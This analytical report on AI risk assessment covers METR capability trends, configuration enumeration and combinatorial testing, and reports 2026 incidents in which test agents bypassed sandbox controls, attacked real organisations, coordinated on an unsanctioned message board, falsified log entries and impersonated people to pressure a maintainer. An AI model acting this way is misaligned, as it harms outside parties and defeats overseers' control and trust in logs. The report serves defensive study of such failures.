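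A few failures are also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. METR runs each task six times. If a model fails all six attempts and the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. This matters especially if an attacker can keep trying, as in the tests of prompt injection, and can easily tell when an attempt has worked.

Test results can also overstate what a model can do. A model may exploit a flaw in the scoring, which METR looks for with automated searches and human reviewers. More importantly, success on tidy test tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of research task that AI can complete in practice. OpenAI's internal figures give him some support. In October 2026, its agents succeeded in an estimated 46% of research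 tasks that would take a person two to four hours, while reports of METR's results put the best models at tasks of about a working week.

Naam's point is compatible with the lower bound, because a benchmark can overstate how well a model does a whole job and still understate what it could do on the benchmark's own tasks with better tools. For threat modelling, it is useful to compare the benchmark with the task an attacker would face. Finding a flaw in a program resembles a benchmark task because the attacker can check the answer, but running a long fraud against a suspicious victim resembles one much less.

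### From an hour to a working week

METR's measurements also show how quickly a judgement about ability can go out of date. METR records how long human experts take to complete software tasks, has each model attempt them, and fits a curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that a human completes in time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can manage. The model usually works several times faster than the human.

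In January 2026, METR gave a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025. On 3 March, METR corrected its fitting software, which had mistakenly included a penalty on β that made all the curves slightly too shallow. In a later note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. The corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was 11 hours 59 minutes.

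The horizon grew about twelvefold in a year, although the figure for the older model predates the correction. The newer figure is also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, and Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying that staff "really mean it" when they call the measurement extremely noisy. Counting only the tasks that METR has kept private reduces the result to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also estimates that errors in the human times may have inflated the figure, because it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

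Even so, the lower end of the newer model's interval is three times the upper end of the older model's, which was 106 minutes. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The increase from one hour to twelve is entirely above 30 minutes, which is a reason to take it seriously.

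The 50% success threshold is a convention that doesn't suit operators or attackers especially well. An operator who needs an 80% success rate gets a much shorter horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. An attacker who can retry may accept 20%, but the data are thinnest for the long tasks that matter most in ruling out a patient attacker. The same curve gives a 20% horizon of about 124 hours, which is an extrapolation because the longest task in METR's set was under 30 hours.

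METR soon ran out of long tasks. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and they don't simply continue the earlier series because METR had changed the tasks.

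According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also tested models' judgement. It asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So skill at long software tasks currently occurs together with weak judgement.

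People who follow the field closely have underestimated its pace. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. By early March, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. By November, models had reached a horizon of a working week on a different set of tasks, which matches her 80th percentile if a working week means 40 hours.

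A judgement about what models can do may also become wrong with the next generation, even on the same test. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Somebody who had tested only the older pair might have concluded that AI could not improve such a program.

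These judgements may now go out of date even faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises a METR investigation at Anthropic that estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (uncertainty range about 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

### A procedure for judging combinations

An analyst should call a combination of traits impossible only if the traits' definitions conflict or a well-supported limit, such as a result in mathematics or physics, rules it out. Every other combination stays in the enumeration, with a note of its plausibility, the evidence, the date, and what would prompt a reassessment. This includes combinations that current models or training methods fail to produce.

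Three degrees of plausibility are probably enough, given Ritchey's warning against fine scales. A combination is "observed" if someone has found it in a real system, "plausible" if current methods could probably produce it, and "doubtful" if attempts to produce it have failed or nobody knows how to try.

For abilities on a steady trend, the analyst can estimate when the note will expire. If the horizon is h and doubles every d months, it reaches tasks of length T after

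d × log₂(T/h) months.

An analyst might judge that no model has a 50% chance of completing software work that would take an expert a month (160 hours). If the horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, that judgement expires after 7.2 months, so one made in November 2026 would need a review by June 2027. The review should come earlier if an attacker needs less than a 50% success rate, or if somebody releases a much better scaffold.

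The table applies the procedure to three combinations, as of November 2026.

| Combination | Judgement | Evidence | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about a random 128-bit key, but states the key reliably | Impossible | There are 2¹²⁸ equally likely keys | Nothing, unless the description changes |
| Retrained to misbehave on one narrow task, but unchanged elsewhere | Doubtful | Zhang and colleagues' attempts with different learning schedules | A method that confines the change, or the discovery of such a model |
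| Completes a month of software work alone, but judges research ideas poorly | Plausible | Reports of METR's November update | New measurements, or June 2027 at the latest |

The first combination is an example of a well-supported limit. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a trillion guesses would find it with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the model has nothing to reason from. But the limit has to be worded exactly. "The model has no password, so it can't log in" is not well supported, because people choose guessable passwords and leave them in files. The limit also doesn't guarantee that a real system keeps the key away from the model, and several test environments in 2026 were less isolated than their operators believed.

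The second combination is doubtful but should stay in the table because it would be particularly dangerous. A model that misbehaves broadly will probably fail an ordinary safety test, but one that misbehaves only when it handles a certain company's payments could pass every general test and be deployed. The analyst might ask for tests on the specialised task and a record of who has fine-tuned the model and with what data.

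The third combination can be dangerous even if a system with poor judgement can't carry out an ambitious plan on its own. A person can supply the judgement by choosing the target and leave the months of programming to the model. Without such a person, poor judgement is itself a hazard in an agent that has a command line, an internet connection and nobody to approve its actions.

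## Test environments of 2026 that were less isolated than declared

An analyst who records that an agent has no internet connection is usually relying on what someone else has said. The declared configuration is the settings an operator believes are in force, which may differ from the effective configuration, the settings actually in force. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that AI agents under test had acted against real people or organisations. The tests measured how well the models could attack computer systems. To see the models' full ability, all three had switched off the filters that normally block such work, so safety depended mainly on limiting what the agents could reach.

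### A network that was open by mistake

In Anthropic's tests, the declared value for network reach was wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a piece of secret text. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the open internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the environment.

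In six runs, three models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model then used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

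Anthropic found these incidents itself, though only after OpenAI had disclosed its own. On 23 July, staff began searching the records of 141,006 runs, and by the next day they had found all three incidents. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The search missed some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which staff found while collecting records for an independent review by METR. They then searched about 481 million records, including many from outside security testing, and found nothing else as serious.

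If someone had tried to open an outside web page from each machine before the tests, they would probably have found the error in minutes. Anthropic now recommends checking every possible route to the internet in advance.

The open network only partly explains what the models did. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 record with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. That is convincing, but the same model would also be a hazard in a configuration where internet access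 is intentional.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They could install software through a shared internal service that held copies of packages. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how agents got past these controls and reached the public internet on 8 July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

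Anthropic's test machines had an open connection from the start, whereas OpenAI's had restrictions that the agents bypassed. A tester who tried to open a web page from one of OpenAI's sandboxes might well have failed and recorded the network as closed. OpenAI concludes that blocking direct access is not enough when agents can reach a shared service that can itself connect to the internet. What an agent could reach therefore depended on the model's skill as well as on the settings, and "no internet" could have been the correct value for a weaker model in the same sandbox.

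The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, although their recorded reasoning showed that they recognised it as outside their task. The board let one agent post credentials for hundreds of others to use, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

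The illustrative field of AI deployments has no row for communication between agents, so an analyst using it would treat 1,200 agents as 1,200 copies of one configuration and consider what a single copy could do. Adding this row, with the values "no" and "yes", would double the permitted configurations from 210 to 420.

This could also count as a wrong value, since OpenAI did intend to keep the agents apart. But its report lists the risks that the network controls were meant to address as uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility of what a model does on the network. It does not include messages between agents among those risks.

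The threat model had no row for communication between agents, which probably affected how staff interpreted the warnings. Agents had been leaving notes for one another since May. On 27 June, responders to a security alert found agents using the package service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the service offline, tightened it and resumed security testing on 7 July. Agents set up a new board the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not known about the board or what the messages meant. If the threat model had included the row, the June discovery would have contradicted its declared value and given staff a reason to review the test.

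The field also lacks a dimension for whether a task can be solved. ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, has 898 tasks, of which 198 have never been solved by any model. Those 198 are 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This is not a controlled comparison, since agents also spend longer on hard tasks and have more time to find the board. But AISI reports that faulty prompts led some of its agents to wrongly believe that no permitted solution existed, and Anthropic says it had never tested a security exercise that combined mixed signs of realism with no solution inside the permitted scope.

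Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and made the connection the next day. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 agent transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the claims in its report, so the account of how the sandboxes were set up comes mainly from OpenAI. They also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

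### Internet access that was open on purpose

In July, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the declared and effective values for network reach were the same. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs and emphasises that no agent escaped from its sandbox. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

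AISI's security staff detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. They relied on general network monitoring because nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents.

Comparing the declared settings with the effective ones would not have revealed a problem here. The agents could contact strangers and propose changes to other people's software, but had no authority to do so. *The Loss of Control Playbook* draws this distinction between affordances and permissions. AISI had opened the network so that agents could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against people. A row for authorised use, with a value such as "downloads only", would show that the agents could reach far more than their task required.

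Writing down the limit, or even telling the agents about it, would not be enough to enforce it. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, but OpenAI's instructions restricted the method agents could use, and many knowingly went beyond it. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and finer controls on network access.

AISI's agents also communicated, without a shared internal service. One left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. When several agents have acting tools and open internet access, an analyst should therefore doubt an operator's declaration of "no communication between agents".

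### Network reach recorded twice

The illustrative field can show the difference between declared and effective network reach by recording each in its own row. This raises the number of configurations from 324 to 972, before exclusions. The exclusions stay the same, except that the one for models without tools now applies to both rows.

With no tools, only one combination of declared and effective reach is possible. Read-only and acting tools allow nine each, for a total of 19. There are also five permitted pairs of access and logging, three levels of approval and two values for memory, which gives

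19 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 570.

| Declared reach | Effective: none | Effective: approved sites | Effective: open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Approved sites | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Open internet | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Declared and effective reach match in 210 configurations. Effective reach exceeds declared reach in 180 and falls short of it in the other 180. An analyst who assumes that the two always match never examines the 180 configurations that reach further than declared.

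Anthropic's incidents belong in the top right cell, where the declared reach is "none" and the effective reach is the open internet. OpenAI's incident belongs there too, or in the cell below if the package service counts as an approved site. AISI's incident belongs in the bottom right cell, where the declared and effective reach are both the open internet, so an analyst cannot assume that a configuration is safe because the two match.

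The 180 configurations that allow less access than declared mostly cause tasks to fail, but they also carry risks. OpenAI found that during training, its models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when they lacked the tools or internet access they expected. The notes between agents began in May, when an agent had a task that depended on a file it could not reach.

Recording both declared and effective reach also affects checks on company rules. Suppose, as in the original example, that a company forbids open internet access without human approval. In the extended field, 60 configurations have effective access to the open internet without approval. Only 20 of them declare that access, so a compliance officer who reads only the declared settings will miss the other 40.

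### Deciding which settings to record twice

Any setting can be wrong, but recording both the declared and the effective value for all six dimensions would make the list too long to read through. It would give 324², or 104,976, combinations. If the exclusions apply to both the declared and the effective settings, 210², or 44,100, remain, and all but 210 of them contain at least one mismatch.

An analyst could allow only one wrong setting at a time, which would leave 1,794 mismatched configurations in addition to the 210 matches. But this would exclude cases like OpenAI's, where the barrier to the internet and the barrier between agents both failed.

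It is better to list separate declared and effective values for a setting only if a wrong value would seriously change the harm and nobody has verified the declared one. This excludes many settings. If an agent is declared to have no human approval and the most powerful tools in the table, the effective values of those settings can't be more dangerous. The same was true of network reach in AISI's test.

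The list is much shorter when the analyst is examining one known deployment, because the declared values are fixed. For example, an unreleased model with acting tools and no approval might be tested in an environment declared to have no network reach, no communication between agents, and complete logs. Network reach has three possible effective values, and communication and logging have two each, so the analyst has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases to consider, including the test as declared.

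Logging is one of the doubtful settings because investigators depend on it and agents may interfere with it. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. The ones they saw were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

This proposal relies on people's judgement of what counts as verified, and that judgement also failed in these incidents. Before July, Anthropic and Irregular would presumably have described the network as closed and seen no reason to list an open network as a possibility. A setting should therefore count as unverified until a written record shows who tested it, when, how and with which model. For a closed network, the test should include escape attempts by an attacker at least as capable as the model, because checking for an open connection would not have been enough at OpenAI.

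A verification also goes out of date, and so does a judgement about which traits a model can combine. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI warns that gaps can appear when several apparently unrelated changes add up over days or weeks, and it is building automated tests to check its research environments regularly. The test should be repeated whenever the model, the network or a shared service changes.

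### What the incidents cannot show about frequency

The rates calculated from these disclosures differ greatly. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, 10 of 122 runs included an unsanctioned action, or about one in 12. The two rates are not directly comparable because AISI gave every run internet access and counted attempts as well as successes, while Anthropic searched runs where access was possible and has not said how many were connected.

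Even AISI's figure is a poor estimate of how often such behaviour occurs in similar tests. The behaviour occurred in one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, nine of 43 with Mythos 5, and none of the remaining 44, which used five other models. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents used what it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other conditions.

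OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, and 1,200 of them used the message board. The 700 that joined the attack were therefore more than half of the agents on the board but a small fraction of all those in the test.

All these agents had instructions to attack something and ran without the usual filters. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its former level when the models ran with the software and instructions of its commercial coding product. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would behave this way.

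The public cases come from organisations that kept records, searched them and published what they found. An operator without logs could have had the same problem and never learned of it. Searches that find nothing are also worth publishing. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, but did not say how many runs the scan covered. Initial results are best treated as provisional, since Anthropic's first search missed the January incident.

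A single well-documented incident is enough to mark a configuration as observed and keep it in the list. To estimate how often declared and effective settings differ, someone would have to test the effective settings in a random sample of environments, including those where nothing went wrong. If an operator tested 100 randomly chosen environments and found no mismatch, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

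## Testing a set of configurations too large to run in full

Listing a configuration takes seconds, but testing one requires setting up the accounts, tools and network, running the model and reading the records. At one working day each, the 210 permitted configurations of the illustrative field would take about ten months, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Analysts therefore have to choose a sample. They can ask experts to think through the system's traits and pick out the worst cases, or use an algorithm to find a small set of tests that includes every pair of settings.

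### One trait at a time

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, rely on experts. Their framework, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, adapts a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate how likely and how severe accidents are. They reject exhaustive listing because nobody can enumerate all the ways AI could cause harm. That is true of harms, but less so of deployment settings, which operators choose. Assessors instead sample the possible hazards, guided by four categories of "aspects":

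- Capabilities are what the system can do, from recognising patterns to complex planning.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows about particular subjects, such as biology or computer security.
- Affordances are the inputs, configurations and surroundings that let it function and interact with the world.
- Impact domains are where the harm occurs: individuals, society or the natural environment.

Most of a deployment configuration falls under affordances. The categories may overlap, so a hazard can appear in several of them. In Ritchey's method such overlaps would be a fault in the table, but here they are deliberate, because the framework is meant for catching hazards and doesn't require counting combinations.

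In bottleneck analysis, assessors raise one aspect to the highest level plausible for the system, hold the others fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They then repeat this for each of the other aspects. The work grows with the number of aspects instead of the number of combinations.

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant that reasons fairly well, knows a little about computer security and works on a copy of the customer's code. Some customers will connect it to live servers, so the assessor raises its system access and finds that a mistaken command could shut down a service. The assessor then returns access to its original level and raises security knowledge. The assistant could now explain to a user how to break into a company, but the user would have to carry out the break-in. Raising reasoning alone gives an assistant that plans well but still knows little about security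 and can't reach anything important.

None of these steps produces an assistant that plans and carries out an attack by itself. The framework therefore adds an interaction analysis, in which assessors ask whether each pair of aspects opens a new path to harm, makes an existing risk worse or changes its nature. Security knowledge and live access together, for example, would let the coding assistant exploit known weaknesses in the servers.

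As an example of three interacting aspects, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that reasoning, security knowledge and privileged access could together enable attack planning that no subset of them could. But reasoning and knowledge are probably enough for planning, and access matters mainly for carrying out the plan. For interactions of three or more aspects, the framework relies on a catalogue of known and imagined threats, because going through every combination would take too long.

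Assessors then break each scenario into steps and estimate the chance of each step, given the ones before it. In simplified form,

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

In an invented example, if the assistant certainly has the capability, the chance of misuse is 50% and the chance that misuse causes harm is 30%, the likelihood of harm is 0.15. That falls in the highest of nine likelihood bands, which runs from odds of 1:1 to 1:10. The bands are wide because precise probabilities for unprecedented events would be misleading. Assessors also choose one of six severity levels, and a table converts likelihood and severity into a risk level. If several scenarios concern the same group of aspects, the final report shows the highest risk level among them, so averaging cannot hide a very bad scenario, as it could in Kilian and colleagues'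 study.

There is little published evidence that the framework works. In 2025 it was a spreadsheet, version 0.9.1-alpha, in "initial user testing", and its case studies were still only planned. Experts from high-risk industries had reviewed it. They liked how it breaks down scenarios and documents uncertainty, and they asked for exercises to calibrate assessors, but their reviews do not show that assessors find more hazards with the framework than without it.

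Coverage is also hard to measure. Assessors decide when they have examined an aspect enough, though they must write down why. The framework offers several depths of assessment, and the shallower ones leave out interactions.

### Covering every pair

Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, measures coverage exactly. The tester builds a covering array, a table with a column for each dimension and a row for each test. In an array of strength two, any two columns contain every permitted pair of values at least once. An array of strength three does the same for triples.

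*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a program that must run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 possible platforms, but 10 tests are enough to include every pair of options from different dimensions, because each test sets all five dimensions and so covers 10 pairs at once.

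For n dimensions with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t values grows roughly in proportion to

vᵗ log n.

Extra dimensions therefore add few tests, while each increase in strength multiplies the number of tests by about v. Ten dimensions with four values each have over a million configurations, but 151 tests cover every combination of values for any three dimensions. Covering them all with randomly chosen tests would take more than 900.

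Free programs, including NIST's ACTS, generate these arrays and can leave out forbidden combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) also discusses the order of the tests, which matters when a team has time for only some of them.

### How many conditions it takes to cause a failure

Testing every pair is useful only if most failures depend on one or two settings. NIST investigated this in studies between 1999 and 2004. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) counted how many conditions each failure required. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the failure requires two conditions.

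They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and compared them with medical device recalls and bug reports for the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei later added network security software and TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which researchers had planted the errors. The table gives the percentage of failures triggered by the stated number of conditions or fewer.

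| Software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| TCAS | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

Testing every pair could therefore have missed between 3% (medical devices) and 47% (TCAS) of the failures. No failure needed more than six conditions, and a tutorial from SBA Research (2019) reports the same with more data, including further studies of MySQL and Apache. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests of every combination of four to six values "effectively exhaustive", but adds that they don't guarantee finding every defect.

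The studies include only failures that somebody noticed and could explain. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, only 109 had enough information to count the conditions needed for the failure. A failure that needs seven conditions is very hard to reproduce, so it may be less likely to lead to a usable report.

The percentages don't measure severity either. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because of a single condition, a horizontal velocity greater than its predecessor's. A rare failure that needs five conditions could do as much damage, so finding 95% of the failures may not remove 95% of the danger.

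An older case, NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, is closer to today's agents because its software planned operations without human intervention. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo report that tests of every pair of inputs found over 80% of two types of planning flaw, but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interface.

### Eleven tests for 63 configurations

The access, tools, network and approval dimensions of the illustrative field have three values each, which gives 81 combinations. Of these, 63 are permitted, because a model without tools has no network reach. They contain 52 permitted pairs of values, and these 11 tests include all of them:

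| Test | Access | Tools | Network reach | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal | None | None | All |
| 2 | Internal | Read-only | Approved sites | Flagged |
| 3 | Internal | Acting | Open internet | None |
| 4 | Hosted | Read-only | Open internet | All |
| 5 | Hosted | Acting | None | Flagged |
| 6 | Open weights | Read-only | None | None |
| 7 | Open weights | Acting | Approved sites | All |
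| 8 | Hosted | None | None | None |
| 9 | Open weights | None | None | Flagged |
| 10 | Hosted | Read-only | Approved sites | None |
| 11 | Open weights | Read-only | Open internet | Flagged |

If all 81 combinations were possible, nine tests would be enough to cover every pair of settings. The first seven tests come from a standard nine-test array. The other two tests in that array give a model network reach but no tools, which is an excluded combination, so each is split into two. Tests 8 and 9 keep "no tools" and remove the network, while tests 10 and 11 keep the network and add read-only tools. The exclusions reduce the number of configurations but increase the number of tests, because a test with no tools can no longer cover a pair that involves a network.

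No set of fewer than 11 tests can cover every pair:

1. "No tools" must occur with each of the three access levels, which takes three tests. None of them has network reach.
2. "Approved sites" must also occur with each access level. That takes three more tests, all with tools.
3. "Open internet" needs another three for the same reason.
4. Read-only tools must occur once without a network, and so must acting tools. None of the nine tests so far has tools but no network, so this takes two more.

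The total is 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 11.

Changing one setting at a time covers fewer pairs of settings than the same number of tests from the table. Suppose an analyst uses the same dimensions and starts with a hosted model with read-only tools, approved sites and approval of every action. Moving each setting in turn to its most permissive value produces four more configurations. These five configurations contain 18 of the 52 pairs, while the first five tests in the table contain 30. The comparison is a little unfair to bottleneck analysis, which helps people think of harms and is not meant to cover pairs, but it shows why the framework needs its separate analysis of interactions.

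### The combination that never appears

None of the 11 tests combines open weights, acting tools and the open internet. Test 7 combines open weights with acting tools, test 11 combines open weights with the open internet, and test 3 combines acting tools with the open internet. The array only has to cover every pair, so it counts as complete without a test of all three. But anyone who downloads a capable model can combine all three, and the developer has no control over this.

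Any other set of 11 tests would have a similar gap. The proof shows that such a set has exactly three tests with the open internet, one for each access level, and at least one of them must use read-only tools. At most two access levels can therefore be tested with both acting tools and the open internet. An analyst could change test 11 from read-only to acting tools without losing any pair, which would fill the gap for open weights. Hosted models with acting tools and the open internet would still be untested, and many commercial agents work that way.

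The algorithm can't fix this, because it treats all values as labels and has no information about which combinations are dangerous. Somebody who understands the danger has to add them by hand, as with the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. Here, the twelfth test should combine open weights, acting tools, the open internet and no approval.

The analyst can also cover more triples. The 11 tests contain 44 of the 96 permitted triples, and covering all of them takes at least 33 tests, just over half of the 63 configurations. ACTS can also require triples for some dimensions and only pairs for the rest. Testing every permitted combination of access, tools and network, and every pair that involves approval, takes 21 tests. Even then, the array might include open weights with acting tools and the open internet only once, in a test where a person approves every action. The analyst would still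 have to request the same configuration without approval.

The catalogue of threats that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend is useful here because it supplies larger combinations that people already have reason to fear, while the array covers pairs that nobody thought were important. A dangerous triple that is in neither will still go untested.

### Whether the software findings apply to AI agents

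Covering arrays do not yet seem to be commonly used to test how AI agents behave in different deployments. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys methods that apply covering arrays to a model's inputs or to its neurons, the small units that compute its internal values. Covering combinations of neurons can take a lot of computation for large models, and it doesn't show how an agent behaves when its deployment changes, such as when an operator connects a mailbox.

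*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes measuring test coverage for agents on five dimensions, including the tools and the language models they use. Model coverage, for example, is the share of the intended models that the tester has tried. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five, so a zero on any dimension makes the total zero. This prevents a tester from ignoring a dimension but does not require testing any particular combination of values. If the four dimensions of the 11-test example were scored this way, three well-chosen tests could get a full score by including every value once, but they would cover only 18 of the 52 pairs.

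The findings about ordinary software may not hold for trained models. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that failures need few conditions because programs contain few complicated branches (points where the code checks a condition and chooses what to do). Among 7,685 branching expressions in aircraft software, 74% involved one variable and 94% involved at most two. Nobody writes such branches into a language model, and its answer can depend on thousands of words at once, so there is no good reason to expect its failures to need at most six conditions.

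Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also restrict the original claim to software that does not depend on complex sequences of events and whose variables have only a few values. An agent that works for hours goes through a long sequence of events, and its input can be almost any text.

The permission checks, network filters and approval rules around the model are ordinary code, so the NIST findings are a reasonable guide to whether a filter blocks a forbidden site under every combination of settings. They are a much weaker guide to whether the model will look for a way around the filter, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

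Investigators could find out how many conditions must combine to cause an AI failure by recreating each incident and removing one condition at a time. The experiments that Anthropic and OpenAI ran after the 2026 incidents are a start, but they are far too few to produce a table like NIST's.

#### Repeated runs

Unlike most conventional software, an agent can give different results for the same inputs, so one run of each test is not enough. An agent may behave safely nine times and delete a database the tenth. By the same calculation as for repeated prompt injections, a tester needs 59 independent runs of each test for a 95% chance of seeing an action that occurs in 5% of runs. That makes 649 runs for the 11 tests and 3,717 for all 63 configurations.

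With about 650 runs available, the tester could instead run each of the 63 configurations ten times. Ten runs have only a 40% chance of revealing a problem that occurs in 5% of runs, but a 97% chance of revealing one that occurs in 30%. Testing every configuration is therefore better for finding frequent behaviour confined to an unusual combination, while repeating the 11 tests is better for finding rare behaviour that depends on only one or two settings. A developer who suspects both could start with ten runs of each configuration and then repeat the most worrying ones.

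*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) makes runs repeatable by replacing the model's replies with fixed ones. This works well for checking how the surrounding software behaves, such as whether an agent's code refuses a forbidden command, but it cannot show how often the real model would issue that command.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a failure. Software testers call this the oracle problem, and the easiest solution is to look for crashes. An agent that sends a file to the wrong person does not crash, so somebody has to define forbidden actions in advance or read the records of what the agent did.

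#### Models that recognise a test

Wisakanto and colleagues warn that testing becomes less effective against models that can detect a test and adapt to it. Such a model might behave well in tests and badly in use. Models can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's models attacked real companies partly because they thought the targets were part of an exercise.

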